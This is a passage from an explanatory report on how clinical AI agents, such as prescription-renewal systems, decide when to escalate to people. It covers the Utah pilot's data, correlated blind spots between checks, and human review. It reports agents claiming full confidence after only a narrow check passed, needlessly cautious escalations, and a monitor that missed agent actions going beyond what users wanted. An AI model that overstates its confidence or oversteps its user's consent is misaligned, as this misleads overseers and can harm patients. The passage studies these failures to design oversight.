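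Hauke and colleagues conclude that the specialist model should do the numerical reasoning and give the agent a finished decision. This fits DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's earlier finding that models given the same accuracy figure escalate at very different thresholds. A developer can avoid this variation by setting the threshold in software. But the experiment by Hauke and colleagues mainly shows that an agent will follow a clear flag, which is much easier than judging the risk.

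A clinic would also need to change the cut-off before using it. Maximising *J* gives equal weight to the share of errors missed and the share of correct predictions flagged. A clinic that considered a missed error 50 times as bad as a review would normally choose a more cautious cut-off. The X-rays came from one institution, and no clinicians assessed whether the agent's escalations made sense.

### Checking the evidence instead of the answer

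Another way to choose cases for review is to ask whether the agent has collected enough evidence for any diagnosis. Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, tested this with Qwen3.5-4B, a model small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers. The agent interviewed a simulated patient, ordered tests and submitted a diagnosis. The same model then judged whether the evidence was sufficient from the history, examination and test results. It did not see the diagnosis or the reasoning behind it, so a persuasive explanation could not influence the check.

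The model rated the evidence on five levels, from "Not sufficient at all" to "Fully sufficient", with values *s* of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Software read the probability *p* of each level, corrected for the model's habitual preference for some levels, and calculated the average:

score = Σ *p*ₖ × *s*ₖ

If the corrected probabilities of the top three levels, from lowest to highest, were 10%, 30% and 60%, the score would be 0.875. This method gave every case in the main test a different score. When the model was asked directly for a number, more than 60% of cases got 0.95 or 1.

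The agent correctly diagnosed 84% of the 551 cases in the main test, which covered seven common acute conditions. The system accepted the highest-scoring half of the diagnoses and sent the other cases to clinicians. Of the accepted diagnoses, 98.9% were correct, and only three of the agent's 88 errors were among them. Running the whole consultation five times and accepting the most consistent diagnoses was equally accurate but took about five times as much computing.

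The results were much worse on cases from nine groups of specialities, where only 55% of the accepted diagnoses were correct. The figure rose to 86% when a much stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, made the diagnoses. A good evidence check couldn't compensate for an agent that drew the wrong conclusion from good evidence.

For example, the agent diagnosed one patient with a milder gallstone problem instead of an inflamed gallbladder, but the evidence received a high score of 0.853 and the system accepted the case. In four other runs with the same ultrasound findings, the agent got the diagnosis right. Comparing repeated runs would have revealed the error, but the evidence score could not, because the evidence was sufficient.

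Running the agent repeatedly did not expose mistakes it made every time. In hospital records of 181 patients with liver cancer, 98.9% of the accepted diagnoses were correct when the records included the radiologists' conclusions. The figure fell to 94.5% without those conclusions and to 84.6% without any imaging reports. Several of the remaining errors appeared in all five runs. The 98.9% is also less impressive than it seems, because every accepted patient had the more common of the two cancers in the study, and a simple search for cancer terms in the reports matched the agent's overall accuracy.

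Qiu and colleagues therefore don't let a hospital switch the system on everywhere. The hospital first tries it on 120 to 300 local cases with known diagnoses, and calculates a lower bound on the accuracy of the accepted half. For an observed accuracy *a* over *n* accepted cases, with *z* = 1.645, the bound is

(*a* + *z*²/2*n* − *z* × √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

If the bound is at least 95%, the system may accept cases based on the evidence score. If the bound is lower, the hospital tests the five-run method, and if that fails too, clinicians review every case. With 150 accepted cases, three errors give a bound of 95.1%, which passes, and four give 94.2%, which fails.

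In 200 simulated trials for each group of cases, this procedure usually allowed the evidence score for the acute conditions and switched to five runs for a harder set of abdominal pain cases. It sent every case to clinicians in all 200 trials with the mixed specialities. When the researchers raised the target to 98%, the level the fictional clinic wants, it sent every case to clinicians in more than 85% of the trials for both the acute conditions and the abdominal pain. Meeting that target would take many more local cases with known answers.

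A renewal agent could use the same design. A second instance could read the record without seeing the word "renew" and judge whether the evidence supports any decision. It would probably notice that the man's last kidney test was 14 months old but miss the record that the agent never opened.

### How Utah's pilot decides who sees a doctor

Doctronic's pilot in Utah combines fixed rules with the AI's judgement. Under the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, signed in October 2025, the patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system then checks the dispensing record, and if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it sends the case to a physician. Otherwise, the AI asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any lab tests the patient should have had.

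The AI also has to escalate when a case is too complex, when information conflicts, or when the patient's condition suggests a complication from the medicine. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and a pharmacist can refer any renewal back to one. The agreement doesn't specify its "predetermined safety thresholds" for complexity, so outsiders can't tell how much escalation depends on rules and how much on the model.

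Lisinopril is on the list of approved medicines, so the pilot could receive a request like the fictional man's. The American dispensing record might not show that a Canadian hospital had halved his dose, so the system would rely on him to mention the change when it asked him to confirm his dose.

Physicians check less as the pilot advances:

1. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
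2. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every renewal afterwards.
3. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month and analyse the escalated cases every quarter.

Becker's Hospital Review instead describes the first threshold as 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. The agreement lists at least nine classes, so counting by class would require at least 2,250 advance reviews and make problems with a rarely used medicine much less likely to be missed.

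The last phase measures the error rate well but does little to prevent harm. If the AI sent 1,000 renewals in a month and 20 were unsafe, a random 10% sample would include two of them on average, and physicians would find those two after the prescriptions had gone out. For the other 18, the patient's safety would depend on the AI escalating the case, or on a pharmacist or the patient noticing the problem.

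### What the first five months show

Utah published data from the first five months, when physicians reviewed the AI's recommendations. According to TechTarget, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed in 91% of those. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information. The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases, and physicians considered 69% of these escalations appropriate and 31% too cautious. For every 100 requests, this gives:

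| | Physician saw a need for escalation or more information | Physician saw no such need | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI escalated | 19.3 | 8.7 | 28 |
| AI recommended renewal | 6.5 | 65.5 | 72 |
| Total | 25.8 | 74.2 | 100 |

On these figures, the AI escalated about 75% of the cases that needed a person (19.3 / 25.8) and recommended renewal in 88% of those that didn't. This is far better than chance, since escalating a random 28% of requests would catch only 28% of the cases that needed a person. But the AI didn't escalate about one in four of the cases that needed a person, and these went to the review that a later phase would remove.

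The 75% figure depends on the assumption that every case in which the physician wanted more information should have gone to a person. Some of those patients may have needed only a lab test that would have come back normal, and then the AI's recommendation would have done no harm. If only half of those cases needed a person, the AI would have caught about 86% of the cases that did.

Other problems could make the 75% too high. Physicians judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered, so if the AI failed to ask the crucial question, the case could look safe to both the AI and the physician. The physicians also work with Doctronic, and anyone who sees a recommendation before forming an opinion may be inclined to accept it. Qiu and colleagues recommend hiding an agent's diagnosis from reviewers for this reason.

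Whether a 9% rate of missed cases is acceptable depends on how much harm a miss does compared with the burden of a physician's review. Reviewing all 72 recommended renewals would prevent the harm from 6.5 missed cases, so it is worthwhile if the average miss is worse than about 11 reviews (72 ÷ 6.5). The fictional clinic considers a wrong renewal as bad as 50 reviews, so it would keep its physicians in place unless fewer than about 22% of the missed cases were wrong renewals.

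The state's policy office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, and said it wasn't rushing to reduce it. That is sensible, because the 8.7 unnecessary escalations take up some of physicians' time, while the 6.5 missed cases could harm patients. Making the AI less cautious would save work but risk more misses, unless it also got better at telling the two kinds of case apart.

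### Later figures from the pilot

Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), a health newsletter article, summarises further data that the public radio station KUER published on 22 October. Patients made 2,317 refill requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600, or less than 26%. In 13 of the renewals reviewed, both physicians disagreed with the AI and flagged a safety concern.

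The 26% and the earlier 72% could both be correct, because a request can fail before the AI makes any recommendation, for example if the patient gives up or the system can't match the name on the bottle. Completed renewals may also be a narrower category than recommended ones. Still, anyone who reads the 72% as the share of requests the system can handle alone will probably overestimate how much work it saves.

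The 13 safety concerns are hard to interpret as a rate without knowing how many renewals two physicians reviewed. If all 13 came from the completed renewals, which numbered fewer than 600, they alone would exceed the 2% error rate that the fictional clinic's 98% threshold allows.

Doctronic says that its AI agrees with human doctors 97% of the time and that there have been no adverse events. If the 97% applied to recommended renewals and the escalation figures stayed the same, the AI would have missed only 2.2 cases per 100 and caught about 90% of those that needed a person. But the 97% could also include agreement on escalations. The absence of reported harm is also weak evidence, because a few hundred renewals might include no serious reaction even if the AI regularly missed cases it should have escalated.

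### The medical board's objections and the state's reply

In an April letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board objected to the way the pilot began and to its design. The board learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and argued that people with medical backgrounds should review such proposals beforehand. It warned that patients who keep refilling a medicine without reassessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The chair, Alan Smith, had told a March meeting that he feared "nothing's going to happen until we have some deaths", KUER reported.

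The Utah Department of Commerce replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that it had adopted many of their suggestions. It did not say whether those reviewers had favoured going ahead. It also said it could change or cancel the pilot, and invited the board to examine the data on agreement and escalation. The department said it was refusing to suspend the pilot because physicians were reviewing every renewal.

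That reason addresses the board's objection only for the first phase. The board's central claim is that every refill needs clinical judgement, and the later phases will test whether most refills can be made without a physician's judgement. The department says that the system must prove consistently safe before each phase begins. The agreement lists measures for this, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but it doesn't set a level the AI has to reach, so the state and the board could disagree about whether 91% agreement is a success.

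The board's case is weaker if it means that clinicians now carefully reassess every refill. According to the state's memorandum on record access, busy practices often approve refills with little individual review. A fair comparison would send the same requests to Doctronic and to ordinary clinics, then have independent physicians with full records count the unsafe renewals from each. The pilot's agreement figures can't provide this comparison because they measure the AI against its reviewers without testing the reviewers themselves.

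By April, about three months in, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said Doctronic had rated its disagreements with physicians as "minor-to-moderate" risks at most. An outside team that tried to manipulate the system had found possible vulnerabilities, but the Office concluded that safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

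Researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August made a more basic objection, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." They noted that public documents don't show that the system can see lab results or physicians' notes.

Utah is nevertheless expanding its programme. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by three more companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and reports that Intermountain and University of Utah Health have signed on. The new projects include acne care and physical therapy after childbirth (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). In June, the state had told Reason that it was exploring using third-party auditors (*Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment*, 2026). It has so far relied on ten volunteer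 clinicians for Doctronic's results. To find cases that should have been escalated but that both the AI and its physicians missed, evaluators would need to compare a random sample of the renewals that went through with the patients' full records.

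## How a model's check on itself compares with outside checks

When a physician approves an unsafe renewal because the AI never asked the crucial question, the same omission causes both the error and the failure to catch it. Engineers call this common-cause failure. The fourth premise of the safety argument is that a check doesn't fail in the same cases as the work. Suppose the renewal agent gets 10% of requests wrong. If the check fails for unrelated reasons and misses 10% of those errors, 1% of requests end in an uncaught error (0.1 × 0.1). If the check tends to fail in the same cases as the agent and misses 70% of the errors, 7% of requests do.

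Reliability engineers express this overlap as a beta factor, *β*, the chance that whatever caused the first failure also disables the check. If the agent fails with probability *p* and the check misses a share *q* of the other errors, the rate of uncaught errors is

*p* × (*β* + (1 − *β*) × *q*)

In the example, a rate of 7% corresponds to a *β* of about two-thirds. Making the check more careful would barely help, because even if *q* were zero, 6.7% of requests would still end in an uncaught error.

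How much additional checks help also depends on whether their failures are independent. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calculates that if ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together only once in ten billion cases.

### How checks come to share blind spots

Models tend to judge their own work leniently when they check it in the same conversation that produced it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) compared how models rated an action in that conversation and in a fresh one. For code patches, the AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh conversation, 0.92 when the patch was in the model's previous turn, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in one response. The ratings rose mostly for incorrect patches. Telling a model that it had written the patch had little effect by itself, and extra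 reasoning didn't reliably remove the bias.

The bias was much weaker when models rated work by people or other models. A developer who tests a self-check on a fixed set of examples will therefore overrate it. Starting the check in a fresh conversation is an easy improvement, but it may not be enough. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, which used longer patches, separate reviewers still did little better than chance.

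Training is another shared cause, and it affects models from different companies too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. A model acting as a judge will then mark a shared mistake as correct. Some of the overlap may come from questions with one very tempting wrong option, but a clinic would face tempting mistakes too.

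Different models also tend to make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3.

Ambiguous instructions can also mislead several systems at once. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same program and found that the programs failed together far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). Two or more of their 48 programs failed together 429 times in a million test cases, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared faults came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

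The clinic's rule requires a kidney test "within the past 12 months" without stating whether to count from the date of the blood draw or the date the result arrives. Two unrelated models could both choose the arrival date. Rewriting the rule would correct both models and cost less than adding a third.

Combining imperfect versions still helps. When Ron and colleagues let three programs vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found that voting among five programs raised reliability from 88% to 91%. That was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently, and the share fell below 30% when one model generated all the programs.

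A check that reads only the same file can't catch an error caused by missing data, such as the unopened record of the man's swollen lips, even if a different model or a physician does the checking. The checker has to get separate data, for example by querying another source or asking the patient about past reactions.

### Fixed rules, tests and different models

Fixed rules and models make different mistakes, so even mediocre rules can be valuable. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested checks on 1,119 proposed agent actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. One check was a set of 174 rules that search an action's text for patterns, and the others were language models.

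| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Actually missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The second model missed only about a tenth of all dangerous actions, but about half of those the first model missed. The rules and the model failed almost independently.

Rules work well only where somebody has anticipated the danger. They missed 52.9% of actions from areas they didn't target. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rules' own miss rate fell by 20%, but the new rules caught nothing that the combinations of three models had missed. A clinic should therefore measure what a new check adds to its existing ones. Yang's experiment had no attacker trying to evade the rules. The rates in the table also count every escalation to a person as a catch, which is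 accurate only if that person notices the problem.

Executable tests, which models increasingly write, have the same limits as rules. In one task from *VerifierBench* (2026), a valid result had to change a user's location and leave the name and email unchanged. A test written by GPT-5.6 Sol rejected all six valid results, and one written by Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 12 of 18 invalid ones because it didn't properly check the name and email.

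An agent can also take a passed check as proof of more than the check tested. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a physically impossible situation that none of eleven models challenged. Some of them ran a tool that checked only whether the times matched, accepted the pass and reported full confidence. Similarly, if the renewal agent's check of the blood sample's date passes, that is no evidence that the dose is right.

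A different model can find problems that no rule covers. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs and documents. Two fresh reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors, and replacing one of them with a review by a different model raised this to 56.7%. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may come from using a better reviewer. A weak outside model brought no benefit. The study is small, and because Song planted the errors, it can't show how often a model overlooks the kinds of mistake it makes itself.

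Developers can hide an agent's reasoning from the reviewer so that a persuasive excuse can't influence the review. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a separate model that reviews commands from the company's programming agent. This reviewer receives the user's messages and the proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations. It still missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action.

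### Guarantees from past cases

Conformal prediction, which Machcha and colleagues used to turn a model's probabilities into a list of likely answers, can also limit how often a system is wrong. The clinic would take *n* past requests for which clinicians had established the right decision, and score each one as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to that decision. It would then sort the scores from lowest to highest and use the one in position

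⌈(*n* + 1) × (1 − *α*)⌉

as the cut-off, where *α* is the error rate it will accept and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 past requests and an *α* of 10%, the cut-off is the 90th score.

For a new request, the system lists every decision whose score is at or below the cut-off. If the list contains only "renew", the agent can act. If it contains both "renew" and "test", the agent escalates. If new requests come from the same mix as the past ones, a new request's score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the list will include the right decision at least 90% of the time.

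This works even if the model's probabilities are poor. Suppose the agent confidently misdates blood tests in 5% of requests, and the clinic wants the list to be right 98% of the time. The misdated cases push the cut-off so high that nearly every list includes every decision. The agent then escalates nearly everything, which is safe but saves no work.

The guarantee limits the average error rate over all requests, but the rate can be higher among the requests the agent acts on. With 1,000 requests and a 2% error rate, up to about 20 lists would leave out the right decision. If the agent acts on only 400 requests and all 20 errors are among them, 5% of its actions are wrong. The 20 errors could also all involve patients with kidney disease.

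The assumption about the mix is harder to meet for agents. Lin and colleagues note that many uncertainty methods assume independent data from one unchanging source, which an agent generally doesn't get over many steps. The clinic can avoid part of this problem by treating each complete renewal as one case, but a new laboratory or a different group of patients would still break the guarantee. Flehmig and colleagues propose an outside monitor that flags unfamiliar inputs and shows a person what the agent is doing, but they warn that a monitor sensitive to every change will also flag many inputs the agent could handle.

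Chatrath and colleagues tested a simpler guarantee on their hospital-record audits. They chose a confidence threshold for each system on 375 cases, froze it and tested it on 375 others. If the system handles a share *c* of the cases with accuracy *a*, and reviewers succeed on the rest with probability *r*, overall reliability is

*R* = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *r*

The researchers assumed that reviewers succeed 90% of the time. Fifteen of the 16 systems met a target of 76%. Fourteen of them sent between 21% and 68% of cases to reviewers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro met it only by sending all of them. To meet a target of 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of cases. No threshold could reach the 98% that the fictional clinic wants, because the reviewers would be wrong too often.

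### Limits on what the agent can do

Limits reduce the harm from a mistake without anyone having to detect it. The clinic could build a renewal tool that accepts only listed medicines, at the dose the pharmacy last dispensed, for at most 30 days. The agent couldn't exceed those limits however confident it was. But the agent could still renew lisinopril for the man who had reacted to it, and it would have to refuse some valid requests.

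Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a system, used in programming, that is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending a company's secrets to an outside address. A person who wants one of these actions has to switch modes or run the command themselves. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking a person for approval.

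### When people approve what a machine proposes

People bring knowledge and common sense that no other check has, but they often don't use them when a machine has already given an answer. This is called automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as relying too much on automated output and discounting information that contradicts it. The report finds evidence of this in medical diagnosis, though the strength of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable.

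*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones, so expertise gave only partial protection. The researchers had invented the suggestions and made 12 of the last 40 wrong, so the figures don't predict error rates in a hospital.

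Better explanations don't reliably help either. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, they sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who checked an agent's work missed small but important errors. A new interface helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

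Human reviewers miss many dangerous commands, and they miss more as permission requests repeat. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, compared with 89% for the company's automated checker. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

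The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the automated checker missed, so adding them as a second check would have cut the miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%. But Anthropic sells the product, and the testers worked in a test environment where they had nothing at stake. A physician who is responsible for a prescription would probably look harder. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

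People may also pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests, although they may reject many plans for reasons other than safety.

*VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that needs testing like any other. A clinic could test its physicians' review by occasionally placing faulty prescription renewals in the queue and counting how many they catch, with safeguards so that none reach the pharmacy.

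| Check | What it catches | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own check | Some slips, at any step | Repeated errors and missing data | Very little |
| Fixed rules and tests | Every case that matches | Dangers nobody wrote down | Work to write and update them |
| A different model | Some of the first model's blind spots | Errors that both models make | Extra model calls |
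| A threshold tested on past cases | An average error rate that is too high | New conditions and errors concentrated in one group | Many cases with known answers |
| Limits on actions | No errors, but it caps the harm | Harm within the limits | Valid requests refused |
| Human review | Unforeseen problems, if the reviewer looks closely | Plausible errors, especially in a long queue | Staff time and delay |

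### The price of too much doubt

A more cautious check catches more errors but also holds up more safe actions. Anthropic's checker starts with a quick filter, which blocks 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones. A second stage then reconsiders whatever the filter flagged. Together, the two stages block only 0.4% of harmless actions but miss 17% of dangerous ones.

If a clinic's checks had the same error rates and 20 of 1,000 renewals were dangerous, the results would be:

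| | Dangerous renewals caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious first stage alone | 18.7 | 83 | 18% |
| Both stages | 16.6 | 4 | 81% |

The cautious version catches two more dangerous renewals and produces 79 more false alarms. Each false alarm delays a patient's medicine and takes up a clinician's time. For a clinic that considers a wrong renewal as bad as 50 reviews, the extra catches still outweigh the extra false alarms, as long as clinicians take every alarm seriously. But if they got used to false alarms and dismissed one in five of the real ones, the cautious version would stop only 15 dangerous renewals, fewer than the two stages stop together.

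Doubt can also damage the work itself, since Theron's models often abandoned sound reasoning when someone inserted a low confidence score.

### Directing attention or granting permission

Supporters of self-assessment argue that it costs little, works at every step and is good enough to decide what people should check first. Results from Chatrath and colleagues support this. Sending reviewers the 22% of audits in which Claude Opus 5 was least confident raised estimated reliability from about 76% to 84%, whereas sending the same share at random would have raised it to about 79%. Training might improve self-assessment further. Prompting models to hunt for bugs also seemed to help some of them, though not reliably.

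Opponents reply that a model's confidence should never permit a high-stakes action, since it may be highest on the errors the model makes every time. If a self-check wrongly raises doubt, a reviewer can correct it, but if it wrongly lets an action skip review, nobody may ever learn of the mistake. On this view, a clinic can add a review because the model's confidence is low but must not cancel one because it is high.

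The disagreement depends partly on whether people can review everything properly. Suppose 100 of 1,000 renewals are faulty, and tired physicians who review them all catch 30 of the faulty ones. They might instead use confidence reports to choose 300 renewals to review, including 60 of the faulty ones. They would then need to catch more than half of those 60 to stop more errors than before. If they caught 80%, they would stop 48 errors instead of 30, but the other 40 faulty renewals would go out unreviewed.

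Opponents can accept this arithmetic and still object to letting the model choose those 40. The clinic could use rules to select the riskiest medicines and patients for review, and use the model's confidence only to order the queue. The model would then not decide which cases get reviewed, but the physicians would have more to review.

### What the law requires

European law requires people to be able to oversee high-risk AI, but it doesn't generally require them to approve each action. *Ethical Risks of Medical AI Agents and a Governance Framework* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes three sets of EU rules that affect medical AI, covering data protection, AI and medical devices.

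Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation already restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows exceptions, including one for explicit consent, but the person can then usually ask for a human to intervene. Whether a routine prescription renewal is significant enough to count is debatable, but a refusal that leaves a patient without medicine is more likely to.

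The AI Act has more detailed requirements. Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk systems so that the people who oversee them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, override their output and stop them. These duties won't apply to AI in medical devices that need outside certification until August 2027 at the earliest, but medical-device law already requires manufacturers to monitor their products after sale.

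*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that nobody can approve every action of an agent that plans and acts over a long task. That is a reasonable objection to approving every database query, but a clinic could require approval for only one of the renewal agent's five tools, the one that sends prescriptions.

The United States has no comprehensive law on medical AI. Li, Zhao and colleagues describe its rules as divided between medical-device regulation and the certification of health software. Federal device law exempts some software that advises clinicians, provided they can independently review the basis for its advice. An agent that renews prescriptions without a clinician can't meet that condition. Losing the exemption can bring a product under device regulation, but it doesn't by itself require anyone to approve each renewal. In Utah, the state's agreement with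 Doctronic requires physician review, which is reduced to a monthly sample in the final phase.
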